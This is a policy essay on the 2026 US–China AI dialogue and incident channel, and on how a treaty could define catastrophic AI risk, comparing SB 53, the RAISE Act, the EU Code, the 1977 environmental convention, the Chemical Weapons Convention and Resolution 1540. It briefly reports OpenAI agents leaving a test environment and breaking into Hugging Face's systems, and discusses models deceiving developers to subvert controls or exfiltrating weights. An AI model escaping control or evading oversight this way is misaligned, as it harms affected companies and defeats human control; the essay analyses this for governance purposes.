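The next step was a protocol against misuse, which Bessent announced on CNBC in May 2026 during President Trump's visit to Beijing. It was meant to set out good practice for keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists and other "non-state actors" (quoted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent*, 2026). Bessent thought China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* adds that he planned to put American practices and values into the rules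 and "roll those out to the world". Beijing would be unlikely to describe an agreement between equals that way.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Bessent had met Chinese officials the weekend before, and the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two presidents then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

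Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi would continue the dialogue at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November.

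### The two texts of September

Each government published its own account of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese passages on AI together, and they are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", followed by a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts differ in three small ways. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while China wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The next exchange was to happen "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. China kept writing "AI", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*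 quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the disagreement over the name does no harm in a statement of intentions. It would matter a great deal in a treaty, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a rule that covered only such systems might not apply to anything that exists today.

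The shared wording is also broader than a catastrophe-only agreement would be. An exchange on "risks and benefits" could cover medicine, jobs or the chip trade. Neither version mentions non-state actors, which Bessent's May protocol covered, although Xi told Trump during the visit that the two countries could jointly guard against the misuse of AI. It is unclear whether the protocol became part of the dialogue or lapsed.

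### What Shenzhen added

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the limit from that interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

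These are different rules. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. A commander could satisfy the second by approving an operation and then letting software choose every target.

There is no agreed text to settle which version the presidents meant. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. That is compatible with what Bessent said but much more general.

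That day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The lack of a similar text on military AI may mean that officials had not finished negotiating one, or that one side preferred to keep the matter vague.

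Trump went further than Bessent at a press conference on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change of tone for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session of the new dialogue, so it is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place.

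A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department, the Treasury, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent saw no contradiction, since he regards the race for better AI as separate from the pledge on human involvement. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage AI's risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

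### What the two governments have not settled

The published texts do not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would then tell the other. Specialists interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen summit offered several answers.

Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson,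 also of Brookings, would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and research accidents.

The reporting threshold affects how much each government gives up. A low threshold would produce frequent reports about a country's own laboratories, some of them embarrassing. Governments could easily accept a high threshold, but the first report might arrive only after people had died.

Who would run the channel is also undecided. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. He expected technical staff to operate the channel, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson wanted news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly. The two countries may need both an office that compares technical reports and a separate line between their presidents.

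Both governments would also have to decide what to share. A useful warning would explain what the system did, how it got in and how to stop it, but those details could reveal the abilities of an unreleased model, or a software flaw that the other side's spies could exploit. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two governments protected sensitive information.

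A warning also does little good if its recipient doesn't believe it. In the November interview quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), the Treasury Secretary said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. If Beijing reported that one of its systems had escaped by accident, officials who share his view might well think the report was a cover story.

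### Why did Washington accept this and reject global governance?

In the week it agreed to the dialogue, the Trump administration told the UN Security Council that it would accept no global regulator. Kratsios repeated the warning when he commented on the agreement with China. The administration may have accepted the dialogue because it is narrow, because it has only two members, or because it is not binding.

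Those who favour catastrophe-only agreements would stress the dialogue's narrow scope. The American proposal before the summit concerned threats to national security, and the published wording does not address speech, bias or the "cultural agendas" that the administration dislikes.

The second explanation fits what Trump says. He described the guardrails as a matter for "the two of us" and suggested that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI. An agreement between two countries has no majority that could outvote the United States and no secretariat that could begin to act independently. Bessent's remark about the American lead also makes more sense in a bilateral setting, where a lead helps in bargaining.

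The third explanation is that both governments accepted the arrangement because it barely limits their sovereignty. Each government decides what to report, lets in no inspectors and can stop at any time.

Earlier American decisions help a little in choosing between these explanations.

| Arrangement | Narrow subject? | Two members only? | Free of binding duties on AI? | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
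| Dialogue and channel with China (September 2026) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | No | No | Yes | Accepted |
| UN scientific panel (February 2026) | No | No | Yes | Voted against |
| Paris declaration (February 2025) | No | No | Yes | Refused |

Washington accepted the New Delhi declaration, so a text need not be narrow or bilateral to win its acceptance. It opposed the UN panel and the Paris declaration even though neither imposes binding duties, so leaving out such duties is not enough, though it may still be necessary. The US–China dialogue has no binding duties either, so none of the four arrangements shows how this administration would respond to an AI agreement that had some.

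The agreement with China has all three features, so it cannot show which of the three explanations is right. Testing them separately would require cases in which only one feature changed. If France and India asked to join the incident channel on the same terms and the United States refused, that would suggest that the number of members was decisive. If China proposed adding hate speech, which its UN ambassador has said technology companies should counter, an American refusal would suggest that the subject matter was decisive. A proposal to turn the voluntary notices into a treaty obligation would test whether it matters that they are voluntary.

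The wider relationship between the two countries could also explain the agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh, after a tariff cut covering 30 billion dollars of trade and before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. A government might have accepted the AI dialogue to get the rest of the package, without thinking much about its design. Several heads of AI companies had also called for stricter regulation that month, and by November Trump was under pressure over technology outages at home.

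The dialogue shows only that an administration that opposes global governance will talk to its main rival about severe AI risks and promise to warn it about some of them. It doesn't show whether either government would accept real limits on its sovereignty to reduce those risks, because the arrangement has not yet required either to do so.

### Could it become something stronger?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead in the AI race but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept restraint. He still considers the dialogue worth having because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

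Others are more hopeful about small first steps. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but said even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo claimed only that an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

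Events since September fit both views. The list of subjects began with incidents and now also includes testing methods, military decisions and unspecified guardrails. Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails in September, told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But the commitments have hardly become firmer, and the newest is less formal than the earlier ones. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the analysis of Xi's stronger position, thinks China's aim in the year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

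McGuire's estimate looks better supported for now, although two months is a short time to judge by. An agreed definition of an incident, or a named office on each side, would be evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be one government telling the other about a failure it could have kept quiet, because that would show it giving something up for the arrangement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

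## How could a treaty define catastrophic AI risk?

The United States and China have promised to warn each other about AI incidents but have not defined what counts as one. Two governments might manage without a definition for a while, but a treaty with many members would need one. The definition would determine what each government has to report or prevent, and therefore how much freedom to make its own decisions it gives up by joining.

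Existing laws and treaties suggest five ways to define catastrophic AI risk. Drafters can set a threshold for harm, describe the harm with adjectives, list particular risks, set a threshold for training computation, or base the definition on a system's purpose.

### An amount of harm

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, dates from September 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, combines an amount of harm with a kind of conduct. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of damage to property, in a single incident. The conduct is a frontier model doing one of the following:

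- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both the specified harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct. Summaries such as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* can obscure this by listing the two as separate items joined by "or". If a frontier model misdirected air traffic through a simple error and killed 200 people, the accident would fall outside the definition because error is not on the list.

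New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state amended the act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment replaced the old term with California's definition. The two definitions now match almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

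An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. There is no basis in AI research for choosing either number, so the choice is political, and treaty negotiators would have to make it again. A lower threshold widens the agreement's scope and so limits national sovereignty more.

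A numerical threshold is useful because governments can count deaths even if they distrust each other. Money is a worse measure for a treaty, since a billion dollars is a small loss to the American economy but more than some island states produce in a year. The words "single incident" also leave a gap, because ten thousand unconnected thefts of 200,000 dollars each would cost two billion dollars in total, though each would fall far below the threshold.

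Negotiators would also have to agree on how closely the AI system must be tied to the harm. Under California's test, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier New York text more narrowly required harm to be a "probable consequence" of that activity. Suppose a company openly shares a model, and someone in another country removes its safeguards and uses it to kill people. The company has contributed to the deaths, but it may not have made them probable. The treaty's choice between those phrases could decide whether the company's home government had breached it.

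Both American laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity. A treaty that gave every member the same exclusion would exempt much of what governments do with AI.

### Adjectives with agreed meanings

The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, bans the hostile use of techniques such as steering storms or causing earthquakes. It applies only to techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" that damage another member. Negotiators agreed on what the adjectives meant, and ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists the meanings:

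- widespread: an area of several hundred square kilometres
- long-lasting: a period of months, or about a season
- severe: serious harm or disruption to people, to "natural and economic resources" or to other things of value

UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* describes these understandings as part of the negotiating record. They are not part of the treaty, but they still matter. The United Nations treaty series prints them beside a government's declaration that it interpreted the treaty in line with them.

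Any one of the three adjectives is enough under the 1977 convention, because they are joined by "or". A protocol to the Geneva Conventions from the same year forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the environment, so all three must apply. An enemy who caused a three-month drought in one small valley might break the convention without breaking the protocol.

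The convention would be a poor model for loss of control, because it covers only deliberate manipulation for hostile purposes and would exclude accidents of any size. Its definition of "widespread" also makes little sense for software. An attack on one cloud company could interrupt service for customers in a hundred countries even if all the damaged machines were in one building. "Severe" is easier to apply to AI, but it is the vaguest of the three terms and might cover a week of serious trouble at one large bank.

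Such wording can also be hard to change. UNODA reports that some governments tried to clarify or remove the adjectives during the original talks and at review conferences in 1984 and 1992, but found no consensus. The 1992 conference did agree that the treaty could cover hostile use of herbicides. When the UN asked members in 2013 whether they wanted a third conference, fewer than ten said yes. An AI treaty that went unrevised for thirty years would stop being useful long before then.

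### A list of risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can follow a voluntary code to meet them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies four risks that they have to assess:

1. Enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors.
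2. Loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
3. Enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation, which means enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or important decision-makers.

A list lets a government act before anyone is hurt, because each entry describes how harm might come about. But it does not specify how large the danger must be. Two governments could both accept the first entry and still disagree about whether a chatbot that saves a chemist two weeks of reading has "significantly" lowered a barrier.

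Lists of risks also tend to be open-ended. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must always assess the four risks but should also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code's examples of where to look include privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and "false content". A treaty would be close to a catastrophe-only agreement if it copied only the first three of the four risks, but it would be a broad agreement if it copied the whole arrangement.

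### A quantity of training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and count later training of an existing model as well as the original run. The cluster of ten thousand chips that needed about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the EU threshold in less than 12 days.

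The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter think the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is becoming outdated. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but in a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to raise it, let companies contest it, or add criteria based on what a model can do. South Korea's criteria already combine compute with capability and effects on society, according to the GCSP piece on rival powers' shared fears.

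Compute is the easiest of the five measures to apply in advance. From 2027, a Californian agency must review the definition of a frontier model every year, and by law it must prefer tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The law does not require an annual review of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

A compute threshold does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. A model above the threshold may only ever be used to draft emails, while a small model trained on biological data may be dangerous and fall far below it. A threshold can determine which developers have to test their models, but the treaty would still need to define the catastrophic risks they must test for.

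### Purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem, since many poisonous substances have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but can also be used as a weapon. The convention does more than list forbidden chemicals. It treats all toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, allows toxic chemicals for purposes such as industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, but only in types and quantities that fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks therefore cannot keep a hundred tonnes of nerve agent.

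Its great strength is covering weapons nobody has thought of yet. When someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added them to the lists in 2019. The lists still matter, because routine declarations and inspections depend on them.

An AI treaty could likewise forbid any AI system intended for mass killing, whatever its size or design. It might also adopt the requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose. A vaccine company has a good reason to run a model that designs proteins, but a law firm that ran one with its safeguards removed would need to explain why.

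The criterion suits misuse, which involves a person with a purpose, but it does not suit loss of control. A company whose system escapes was probably trying to build a useful product or to test one, and any treaty would permit both purposes.

### Levels that change

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong argued in 2026 for risk levels that change over time instead of a fixed threshold. The European threshold shows the appeal of this approach, because it covered only a handful of models when legislators chose it but may soon cover hundreds, and governments can be slow to update it.

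Developers already use tiers of this kind. Under the EU Code, companies define their own risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier their models have reached. California's law also allows for several tiers. Under a treaty, governments might agree on the tiers and move a model up when tests revealed a new dangerous ability, with stricter duties at each tier.

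Joining is difficult for a sovereign state because it would be accepting rules without knowing what they will cover later. A government might join when the top level covers no existing model and find three years later that it covers the country's leading company. Someone also has to decide when to change the levels. If every member has to agree, the levels may become as fixed as the adjectives in the 1977 treaty. Letting a majority or a panel of experts change them would mean that members have delegated considerable authority.

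The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial model for defining catastrophic AI risk. Its members can change its lists of chemicals by a quicker procedure than the one for amending the main text, so they can update technical details without changing the prohibition. An AI treaty could define a catastrophe in its main text, put the technical thresholds in an annex, and let a state that objects to a new threshold keep the old one for a limited time.

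### A sample clause and six events

These methods can work together. A short clause that borrows from several of them might read:

A treaty could define a catastrophic AI event as one in which an AI system causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or probably would have if nobody had intervened, by (a) giving expert-level help towards a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, (b) attacking computers on which people's lives depend, or (c) acting outside the control of those responsible for it. Changes in people's opinions and falls in share prices would not count as harm. Each party would have to notify the others within 72 hours of learning that an AI system had done (a), (b) or (c) on its territory, even if nobody was harmed.

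Members could attach heavier duties to an event under paragraph 1, such as suspending the system or allowing an investigation.

Six events show how the definitions differ. Two of them happened in 2026:

- **The Hugging Face break-in.** Public accounts of what OpenAI's agents did in July mention no deaths or injuries.
- **The Medicare portal.** The health statistics that an OpenAI agent accessed in Australia were on a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

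The other four are invented:

- **The pathogen.** Terrorists make a dangerous virus with expert-level help from a model, and police seize it before they can release it.
- **The hospitals.** Criminals set an AI agent loose, and without further supervision it shuts down 30 hospitals for five days. Estimates of deaths and serious injuries from delayed treatment range from 30 to 80.
- **The market crash.** AI trading systems all sell at once and wipe two billion dollars off share prices.
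- **The persuasion campaign.** A government uses a model to send personalised political messages to 20 million people abroad during the three months before an election.

The column for adjectives uses only the meanings agreed for the 1977 convention. It leaves out the convention's requirement of hostile use, which would exclude accidents.

| Event | Harm (SB 53) | Adjectives (1977) | List (EU Code) | Purpose (chemical weapons model) | Sample clause |
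|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, too little harm | Unclear, perhaps "severe" | Yes, loss of control and cyberattack | No, OpenAI was testing | Notify |
| Medicare portal | No | No | Unclear | No, unless the operator meant harm | Notify if the agent was out of control |
| Pathogen | Not before release | Not before release | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic event |
| Hospitals | Unclear, near the line of 50 | Yes, "severe" | Yes, cyberattack | Yes | Notify; catastrophic if more than 50 |
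| Market crash | No, share values do not count | Probably, harm to "economic resources" | No | No | No |
| Persuasion campaign | No | Possibly, if effects last for months | Yes, manipulation | Unclear | No |

The table has no column for a compute threshold because what the threshold covers doesn't depend on what the model did. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whether the model broke into a company or wrote a poem. This matters most in the pathogen case, since the terrorists might have used a small model that the threshold wouldn't cover.

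Whether the Medicare case resembles loss of control depends on how the agent got the health statistics. If a user asked for them and the agent opened a public page, nothing went wrong. If the agent got past a barrier on its own initiative and its operators did not notice, the case looks much more like loss of control, even though the statistics may have been harmless.

The market crash is the easiest to exclude. A two-billion-dollar loss exceeds a one-billion-dollar threshold, but a single large company can lose that much market value in an ordinary afternoon and regain it the next day. California and New York both exclude falls in share value from damage to property. Under the 1977 wording, governments would have to argue about whether lost share value is harm to "economic resources".

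The hospital example shows a weakness of any fixed death threshold. Doctors can rarely prove that a particular patient died because an ambulance had to drive further, so investigators would estimate the toll by comparing deaths in those weeks with deaths in a normal year. A government with something to hide could choose a method that put the toll at 49, just below the threshold.

### Why a harm test acts too late

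California's test does not clearly cover any of the six events, partly because of how the examples are written. A released pathogen that killed 500 people, for instance, would certainly count. But the events the test leaves out include those that other governments could learn the most from while there was still time to act.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, which includes harm that hasn't happened yet, and large developers have to explain how they assess such risks. But they only have to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines more narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The GCSP piece presents the law as requiring reports of both, which makes it sound broader than it is.

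Even without casualties, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI, but perhaps not if they simply found a security flaw. New York requires reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but these deadlines apply only to reportable incidents.

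Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula from security planning that helps explain the gap:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is who or what might do harm and how capable they are, vulnerability is the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting damage. A death count measures only consequence, and only for whichever target was hit. In the Hugging Face case, the consequence appears to have been modest, but agents had left a test environment and entered another company's systems. If the same agents had reached a hospital network, only the vulnerability and consequence would have been different.

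The EU Code is better because it covers some incidents in which nobody has died. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code also defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. However, companies report data on near misses only as background to a serious incident, so a company might have several near misses and never report them.

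The sample clause separates notification from catastrophe for this reason, but it has two problems. Kind (c) is far too broad, because a shop's chatbot that grants a refund against its instructions is also acting outside its owner's control. A compute threshold could limit (c) to frontier models while leaving (a) open to models of any size. The phrase "would probably have caused" also requires governments to agree about something that did not happen. For example, police who seized a virus would say they had saved thousands of lives, but the model's country of origin might say the virus would never have spread.

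The clause also would not restrict training. A limit meant to prevent loss of control would need a threshold that developers could apply before they built anything, which would have to be based on compute, tested capabilities or both.

### The trouble with manipulation

The EU's list and the Strategic Foresight Group's both include manipulation. Covering it would defeat much of the purpose of limiting a treaty to catastrophic risks.

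Anyone applying the Code's wording has to decide when persuasion becomes distortion. Advertisers, political parties, health ministries and state broadcasters all try to change what large numbers of people believe, and many of them tailor their messages. Whether a message distorts people's beliefs depends partly on what the person judging it thinks those people ought to believe, whereas two laboratories testing a virus should agree on whether it is lethal.

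European experience suggests that better drafting would only partly help. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) found that the draft act's rule on manipulation used vague concepts, and proposed tighter definitions. The final act's explanatory text (European Commission, *Recital 29*) still refers to systems with the aim "or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so a system might qualify even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. The legal scholar Therese Enarsson finds that the EU rarely defines disinformation precisely when it regulates social media. The EU avoids outright censorship by having large platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission steers them with guidance that is not legally binding.

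Groups may also ask for a general entry to be made more detailed. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) asked for the list of AI risks to name specific threats to elections, such as personalised political advertisements, deepfake messages and fabricated news about the vote. This is a sensible request from a group that works on democracy, but it is also a request for rules on particular kinds of speech, which a narrow agreement was supposed to leave to each state.

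If a treaty listed AI-enabled manipulation as a catastrophic risk, the United States, a leading AI power, might refuse to sign. Its current administration has complained of "cultural agendas" in international AI rules. A government that censors its press might sign gladly, then describe foreign news or its own opposition as AI-enabled manipulation and cite the treaty to justify controls it already wanted.

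A forged warning of a missile launch, in the voice of a general, could still do more harm than most cyberattacks. A treaty could address such cases by banning certain methods, such as using AI to impersonate a head of government or fake a military alert, without restricting what messages say. Investigators would then have to establish who sent a message, which is a question of fact, but not whether millions of voters had been wrong to believe it.

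### Who decides disputed cases?

A vague definition gives power to whoever interprets it. California's law can be somewhat vague because the state's attorney general can take a developer to court, where a judge will settle what "materially contribute" means. Countries have no such authority above them unless they agree to create one.

The simplest arrangement is for each government to decide whether an event on its territory meets the definition. A government gives up almost no sovereignty this way, but it would be judging events that could embarrass it. In the hospital example, it could choose its own method of counting.

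Any member of the 1977 convention can also request a committee of experts, which finds facts and gives its views on the problem. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. In an AI treaty, this complaint procedure would be weak against the United States and China, where it would matter most, because both are permanent members of the Council and can veto its decisions.

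Governments would accept a committee limited to finding facts more easily than a court. The committee could report how an AI agent escaped, what it reached and whether anyone was hurt, and each government would decide for itself whether the treaty's definition applied. Precise definitions would help, because a committee can count injuries or check a training record but cannot establish as a fact that an effect was "severe".

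Even fact-finding requires access to evidence. A foreign committee investigating the Hugging Face break-in would have needed OpenAI's records of what its agents did, and if the company had refused, only American authorities could have forced it to hand them over.

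## Do rules against misuse and limits against loss of control cost states the same?

An agreement limited to catastrophic risks could require a state to give up very little sovereignty or a great deal, depending on whether its rules address misuse or loss of control. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a virus and a company whose model escapes its control could both cause the sort of catastrophe that the treaty would define. Stopping the terrorist means policing someone the government already regards as an enemy. But to prevent the escape, the government may have to restrict its own best laboratory, and perhaps its armed forces, while relying on a rival to do the same.

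The UN Security Council made a rule against the misuse of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004, so governments have more than twenty years' experience with such a rule. They have no comparable experience with limits against loss of control.

### Resolution 1540

The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. The text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, gives every state three main duties:

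1. Give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, own, move or use these weapons, or to help or finance others who do.
3. Control the weapons and related materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

The Council also called on states to report within six months on what they had done. A committee of Council members follows up on the reports but has no inspectors, and its experts visit a country only by invitation.

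Most of these rules add to a government's authority over its own territory. The government gains new criminal laws, stronger customs controls and a reason to license trade. It gives up the freedom to arm terrorists, which few governments would defend in public.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, point out that this includes ordinary companies that lack the necessary permission, as well as terrorists. An AI treaty with the same definition would cover a gang running a stolen model, but not a government laboratory, and probably not a company whose government had licensed its training run.

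The duty to control materials at home applies to whoever holds them, so a state must also secure its own stocks. But it only has to guard those stocks, and can keep as much as its other treaties allow.

Resolution 1540 arguably already covers part of what an AI misuse rule would. It requires states to outlaw helping terrorists make biological weapons, whether the help comes from a chemist or from someone running an AI model. The resolution's "related materials" can also include technology on a country's own control list, which could include an AI model. A new rule on biological weapons would therefore mainly add duties for AI developers, such as screening their users. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

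### The objections in 2004

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it make decisions that bind all UN members. It normally uses this power against a particular threat. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, this was only the second time it had made sweeping general rules, after a counter-terrorism resolution that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

India objected that fifteen states were legislating for everyone and would then supervise the results. Its representative asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the phrase "to combat by all means" might justify using force, and Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Pakistan also refused to automatically accept lists of controlled goods drawn up by closed groups of exporting countries. Norway complained instead that preventing the spread of weapons and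 getting rid of them were "two sides of the same coin".

The governments in the debate agreed that the law had a gap on terrorists. They disagreed about who should fill it and whether to accept a rule that did not limit existing arsenals. A misuse rule for AI could easily provoke the same complaints, for instance if the few countries with frontier laboratories set the thresholds for everyone else, or if the rule exempted those laboratories.

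The resolution bound every UN member at once, so it can't show how many would have joined voluntarily. Some governments wanted a treaty instead, although negotiating one could have taken years. Any of the five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on AI, and the United States told the Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

### Uneven results

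The Council's committee last carried out a full review in 2022, and the next is due by December 2027. Drawing on the 2016 and 2022 reviews, the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI, 2024) concludes that states are still far from full and uniform implementation, and that African states have much left to do.

More recent figures show that most states have reported on the resolution, but a report doesn't prove that a state has carried it out. In October 2025 the 1540 Committee (2025) reported that 185 UN members had submitted at least one report and eight had not. Only 39 had submitted a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, have passed national export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

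The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, found that more frequent reporting had not necessarily given a reliable picture of what governments had enacted. Implementation rates had risen in some countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the quality of implementation had not always improved in ways that would reduce the danger. The Council also set no deadline for implementation, according to APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*.

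Many governments seem to lack staff and expertise more than willingness. Costa Rica's April 2026 workshop on its plan involved more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, and Germany paid for it. Yet although 46 states and 20 organisations offer help with the resolution, the committee received only five requests in about a year. Writing a request takes staff too, but some governments probably have more urgent problems than keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists.

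Even this light supervision has caused arguments about delegation. The committee has a group of experts, with six of its nine posts filled in March 2026. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) reports that the United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The same American administration voted against a UN panel of AI scientists. One difference is that the weapons experts mostly help other countries tighten their controls, while the AI panel assesses a technology in which American companies lead.

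### How the two kinds of rule compare

The fullest proposal for a loss-of-control limit is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cap the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The table compares such a limit with a misuse rule like resolution 1540.

| | Misuse rule | Loss-of-control limit |
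|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Terrorists, criminals and unlicensed companies | The state's own laboratories, leading companies and, unless exempt, armed forces |
| What others need to check | Whether the state has suitable laws and enforces them | Whether the state is hiding a training run or a research project |
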